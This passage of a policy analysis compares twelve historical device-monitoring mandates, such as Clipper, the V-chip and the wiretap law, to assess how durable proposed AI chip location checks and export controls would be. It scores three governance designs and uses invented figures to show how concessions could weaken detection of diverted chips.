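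| India's Sanchar Saathi app, 2025 | Withdrawn | Executive act | Design | Secret | Government | Phone makers | Slight | Observes | No | No |

The TPM and the Pentium III serial number help show what buyers will accept, though neither was a mandate. The table leaves out Russia's compulsory messenger app because Apple and Samsung had already left that market.

### The features that fit the outcomes

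Customers could avoid seven of the twelve features by buying something else, and only one of those seven, the TPM, has lasted intact. They could not avoid the other five, and three of those are still in force. The other two were reversed by a court ruling (the broadcast flag) and a public backlash (Sanchar Saathi), not by lost sales.

Survival is even more closely associated with a clear benefit to the owner. Emergency location, the V-chip and the TPM all offered one, and all three survive. The wiretap law survives without one, but customers could not avoid it and the police wanted it badly enough to defend it. A feature therefore seems to last only if owners want it, or if they cannot avoid it and an agency relies on it.

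Both mandates that officials use regularly apply to telephone carriers, which the FCC had already regulated for decades. When carriers missed deadlines, the FCC could set new ones without giving up the requirement. The carriers' customers also had no substitutes, so we cannot tell from these cases whether regulation or the lack of substitutes mattered more to the mandates' survival.

The best evidence on how legal basis affects survival comes from comparing the V-chip with the broadcast flag. Manufacturers had to pay to put both features in television sets, and neither sent data to anyone. Powerful companies backed the flag, while the networks at first attacked the V-chip. But the judges struck down the flag because Congress had not passed a law for it, as it had for the V-chip. A statute does not guarantee survival, however. France made key escrow compulsory by law and abandoned it in under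 three years. Some features can also start without a statute, as emergency location did under an FCC rule. Nvidia seems to want the security of a statute for some of the rules it now faces. Martin reported in CRN that on 30 November 2026 the company urged Congress to provide "statutory authorization" for the new limits on remote access.

None of the four designs dictated by government lasted, and none of the three secret cases survived intact. Five of the nine open features also failed, so openness did not ensure survival. Clipper and Sanchar Saathi, which put data under central government control, both failed, but so did key recovery, which relied on private keyholders. There is no pattern in who paid. Manufacturers paid for the V-chip and would have paid for the flag, and the wiretap law spread to broadband after federal funding had stopped.

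Industry support and security failures, two common explanations for a mandate's fate, do not explain these cases well. The broadcast flag failed despite industry support, and Intel dropped a serial number that had been its own idea. The wiretap law has survived even though Chinese hackers targeted the intercept systems it requires.

No government in the twelve cases could switch off equipment that somebody else had bought, so the cases are not a direct test of a kill switch or an operating licence.

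### How much twelve cases can show

Even if each of the nine features had only two possible values, there would be 512 combinations, and the twelve cases can cover at most twelve. Many quite different rules would therefore fit the same outcomes, and some features would appear to matter by chance.

The apparent importance of a benefit to the owner illustrates the problem. Four of the twelve features lasted, including all three with a clear benefit. If someone shuffled the outcomes among the cases at random, those three would all land among the survivors with a probability of:

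4/12 × 3/11 × 2/10 = 1.8%

This evidence is only as strong as the judgement that key recovery, the Pentium serial number and Sanchar Saathi offered slight benefits. Someone who did not know the outcomes might have counted all three as beneficial, because key recovery offered companies a spare key, the serial number helped them track their machines, and people were downloading Sanchar Saathi by choice. Three of six beneficial features would then have lasted, and a random shuffle would give at least that many 27 per cent of the time.

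The cases also influenced one another. Nine of the twelve are American, and eight began between 1993 and 1999. Key recovery was Clipper's successor, and the committee behind the wiretap law took care to separate its bill from Clipper. The cases resemble a few long arguments, often involving the same people, more than twelve separate experiments. The cases from 2025 have also had little time to change, whereas the wiretap law was only partly implemented in its first decade.

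Selection bias is a more serious problem. People remember Clipper because it was contested, and contested mandates leave petitions, hearings and court rulings for historians to use. Mandates that nobody fought are easy to overlook. Large ships have to carry transponders that report their position, and European lorries have to carry tachographs that record drivers' hours, but neither is a standard example in debates about chips. If twenty such mandates had survived alongside these twelve cases, the survival rate would be 24 in 32, or three quarters, instead of one third. Plans that officials dropped before announcing them are also missing, and including them would lower the rate. The survival rate in the table is therefore useless as a forecast.

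Choosing famous failures also exaggerates the power of public opposition. Almost every well-known case, including those that lasted, had organised opponents, so the presence of opponents in the failed cases does not show that they caused the failures. It would be better to collect every proposal of a certain kind, whatever became of it. *How Reform Happens* (Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer, 2026) did this for business regulation, covering 3,590 successful and failed reforms in 189 countries between 2005 and 2022. Nobody appears to have built a comparable collection for monitoring mandates.

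Comparing similar cases is more reliable than counting. Comparing the V-chip with the broadcast flag suggests that legal authority matters. Clipper and the wiretap law were both meant to preserve wiretaps in the early 1990s, but only the wiretap law was compulsory, which suggests that closing off substitutes matters. Intel had a part in both the Pentium serial number and the TPM, and buyers came to accept the TPM, which protected their files. This suggests that usefulness to the owner matters. However, each pair also differs in other ways.

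### What research on lasting laws adds

Political scientists have asked the same question about laws in general. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows what happened to American reforms after Congress passed them, including reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airline regulation and emissions trading. The book is based on six case studies, according to *How to sustain reforms*, a review by the Harvard professor Steven Kelman (2008). Kelman led one of the six reforms, the overhaul of government purchasing in the 1990s, so his approval of the book is not entirely impartial.

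Patashnik studied reforms that served the general public and had no powerful interest group behind them. He found that those that lasted destroyed an existing "policy subsystem", the settled network of agencies, legislators and interest groups that runs an area of policy. New groups then had a stake in the new arrangement.

The wiretap law fits the second half of this argument better than the first. It destroyed nothing, and lasted largely because it preserved the existing relationship between police and telephone companies. But it also gave people new reasons to keep it, as manufacturers developed intercept software, carriers installed it and police came to depend on it. The emergency location requirement gained similar defenders in the call centres. However, the wiretap law had the FBI's support from the beginning, whereas the reforms Patashnik studied lacked such backing.

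The Chip Security Act is closer to his subject. Its benefit, fewer chips reaching a rival state, would be spread over the whole public, while the costs would fall on a few companies that can afford lobbyists. Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive on 3 December that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier chip bill of his. Companies that sell tracking technology could become a new interest group supporting the Act, but they are much smaller than Nvidia.

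The timing of costs and benefits also matters. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, Congress expanded Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, in 1988, but repealed the expansion after older people protested at having to pay premiums at once for benefits that would come later. Patashnik and Zelizer call Medicare itself a tremendous political success, though it did not lead to coverage for other groups as some of its sponsors had hoped. They write that President Johnson had expected older people to defend their new benefits. The chip bill's timing resembles that of the 1988 law, because exporters would have to comply by a fixed date, while any relaxation of controls in return would come later and at Commerce's discretion.

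Other evidence casts doubt on the idea that policies build their own support. *How long do policy changes matter?*, a summary of research on referendums, mainly in American states, found no sign that voters changed their minds in response to a policy or that support grew over time. The data best fitted the explanation that people stopped thinking about the issue after the vote. The V-chip fits this explanation well, since it is still in place but most people are no longer aware of it. The finding also suggests that a chip mandate that survives its first few years could last without ever becoming popular.

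Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, used statistical analysis to examine how conditions at the time Congress passed a significant law affected the probability that it would later amend that law, whether to strengthen or weaken it. Laws passed by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws passed by strong, unified ones. Divided government, ideological disagreement between the House and Senate, later political conditions, and the actions of the courts also affected durability.

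These findings fit the cases only loosely. One party held the presidency and both chambers when Congress passed the wiretap law in 1994, as the theory would predict for a law that lasted. But the V-chip law has also lasted, and it came from a Republican Congress and a Democratic president. Most of the failures were never Acts of Congress, so the theory does not apply to them. Counting amendments also measures something narrower than political durability. The FCC extended the wiretap law to broadband without any amendment, and a count of amendments would not show that for years few landline switches had the wiretap software turned on.

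The theory gives mixed predictions for the Chip Security Act. Republicans hold the presidency and both chambers, which favours durability, but some of the bill's supporters hope to export more chips and others fewer. Senator Elizabeth Warren summed up the measure by saying "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The June text would not ensure that, since Commerce could accept audits instead. If supporters discover after enactment that they voted for less than they thought, some of them will push to amend the law.

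### Scoring three chip designs

The comparison can be used to score three designs: the Act's flexible check for diversion, a licence that a chip needs to operate, and an open guarantee processor whose rules several states control. On each feature, a design gets +1 if it resembles the cases that lasted, −1 if it resembles those that fell, and 0 if the answer is mixed or unknown. The scores leave out who pays, because it did not fit the outcomes, and disabling, because no case tested it. They assume that Congress passes the first two designs as statutes and that governments have agreed on the third.

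| Feature | Flexible diversion check | Licence to operate | Guarantee processor under several states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | +1: statute | +1: statute | 0: an agreement that states could leave |
| Goal or design | +1: Commerce can accept several methods | 0: a goal that only one kind of mechanism meets | −1: a prescribed processor and enclosure |
| Workings | 0: public rule, but possibly private software | 0: the same | +1: open design |
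| Who holds the data | 0: companies, though Commerce may keep a record | −1: the regulator sees every application | +1: owners can prove facts without handing over data |
| Benefit to owner | 0: perhaps easier export approval | −1: deters theft, but adds a risk of stoppage | 0: protects models, if the owner keeps control |
| Substitutes | 0: few now, more in China each year | 0: the same | 0: depends on whether China joins |
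| Industry already regulated | 0: exporters need licences, owners do not | −1: nobody licenses the running of a chip | −1: no such regulator exists |
| **Total** | **+2** | **−2** | **0** |

The totals weight every feature equally, which has no basis in the history, so their order matters more than their exact values. The flexible check stays ahead of the licence whichever single row is removed. Its lead over the guarantee processor is less secure, because the two tie if the row on goals and designs is removed.

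The flexible check's legal basis is close to settled. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to put the three chip measures into the defence bill, and that Senator Scott's approval on 3 December was the last they needed. The bill was not law as of 6 December. The check could also score better on data. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The wiretap law similarly requires a carrier's employee, not the police, to turn on each intercept.

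Location checks on AI chips are weakest in their benefit to the owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that the checks would give owners a cheap way to show that they still have their chips and are obeying export controls. This helps owners only because the controls exist, but passports are useful for the same reason, and most travellers accept them. Owners would benefit if, for example, the checks got a customer in Malaysia faster approval for its next order, but they would gain almost nothing if BIS collected the results and still treated every buyer in the country alike.

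An operating licence has the lowest score even without counting its power to stop a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)*, a survey of such mechanisms, finds that those with the strongest enforcement also provoke the most severe political objections. It predicts that importing states will resist remote disablement because it would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over their equipment. Subtracting another point from both designs that can stop a chip would leave the licence at −3 and the guarantee processor at −1. This prediction is reasonable, but it comes from argument and not from the twelve cases.

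A licence would also give foreign governments a stronger reason to favour local chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that Beijing can already do so by approving imports of American chips selectively, or by allowing them only to companies that also buy Chinese ones.

The guarantee processor's middling score is too generous, because the scoring starts after adoption, which is the hardest step. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that sharing authority among several governments could ease fears of American control, but that nobody has implemented a detailed design. *The Open-Weight Paradox (2026)* considers adoption, rather than technical feasibility, the main obstacle to governing AI through hardware. It argues that manufacturers would prefer one multilateral standard to several national ones, and suggests paying for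 the first governed chips in public services such as hospitals and schools.

That approach has some support in the record, since the TPM spread through useful products before anyone made it hard to avoid. But the OECD's members declined to endorse key escrow in 1997, even though the United States was asking them only to approve a policy. A shared processor would need rival governments to trust the same hardware and agree on what it may block. If they managed it, the rules might be very durable, because no single government could weaken them alone, though a bad rule would be just as hard to correct.

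### When a concession weakens the check

The flexible check scores well partly because it asks for so little. Each concession that makes it easier to accept can also make it easier to evade, and some concessions cost far more than others. The total share of diverted chips that a rule would catch is:

share caught = sum over all routes of (share of diversion by that route × chance of catching a chip on it)

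The next table uses invented figures to show how this works. It starts with a strict rule that catches 60 per cent of diverted chips on every route, then adds one concession at a time.

| Route | Share of diverted chips | Strict rule | Large cloud companies certify their own chips | Chips sold inside the US also exempt | Scheduled audits also replace location checks for resellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
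| Large cloud companies | 5% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Resellers and small data centres abroad | 65% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| US buyers who smuggle chips out | 30% | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| **All diverted chips caught** | | **60%** | **58%** | **40%** | **14%** |

Letting large cloud companies certify their own chips would barely weaken the scheme, because few smugglers use that route, and it could win over some of the most powerful potential opponents. Exempting domestic sales would weaken the scheme more. Replacing location checks with scheduled audits at the riskiest firms would make it ineffective, though it would still count as the same law. The actual losses in effectiveness would probably be larger than estimated here, because smugglers would move to the least guarded route.

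The wiretap law shows that a concession can also become more harmful over time. Exempting internet providers hindered the police little in 1994 but a great deal ten years later, when the FCC used a contested reading of the law to undo the exemption. For chips, the exemption most likely to become more harmful is probably the one for equipment inside the United States, if smugglers switch from foreign resellers to American ones.

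CSET advises letting each company choose its own method at first, accepting some early weakness in order to learn. After a period of testing, BIS could impose the best one. CSET judged the methods by their accuracy, security and repeatability, and by whether officials could verify the results. It preferred response-time checks backed by physical inspections to inventory tools, video tours or mailing in chips. But it said even this combination has "significant shortcomings" and would help mainly by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs. Tech Policy Press is more pessimistic, arguing that location data would be of little use without vast infrastructure and reliable cooperation from other countries.

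Starting flexibly makes sense only if the second stage follows. Under the June text, Commerce "may" require stronger mechanisms, but by then the companies that chose the cheapest method would have a settled arrangement, and Patashnik's work suggests that they would defend it. The easy first stage could then become permanent, leaving the law in force but little used, like the V-chip mandate.

Emergency location is the only requirement in the table that became much more demanding and still lasted. The FCC set a measurable accuracy target and tightened it as the technology improved. Carriers could dispute the target, but they could not claim to have met it by holding an inspection. Commerce could similarly require companies to confirm the location of a set share of their exported chips in each region every quarter. Exporters could choose their method as long as they reached that share, and BIS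 could raise it without a new law from Congress.

Rewards could also partly replace today's concessions. Rudometkin's reselling company, for example, would accept tracking software in return for easier approvals. If Commerce decided faster for buyers who accepted the stronger check, those buyers would have a reason to choose it and to object if a later administration removed it.
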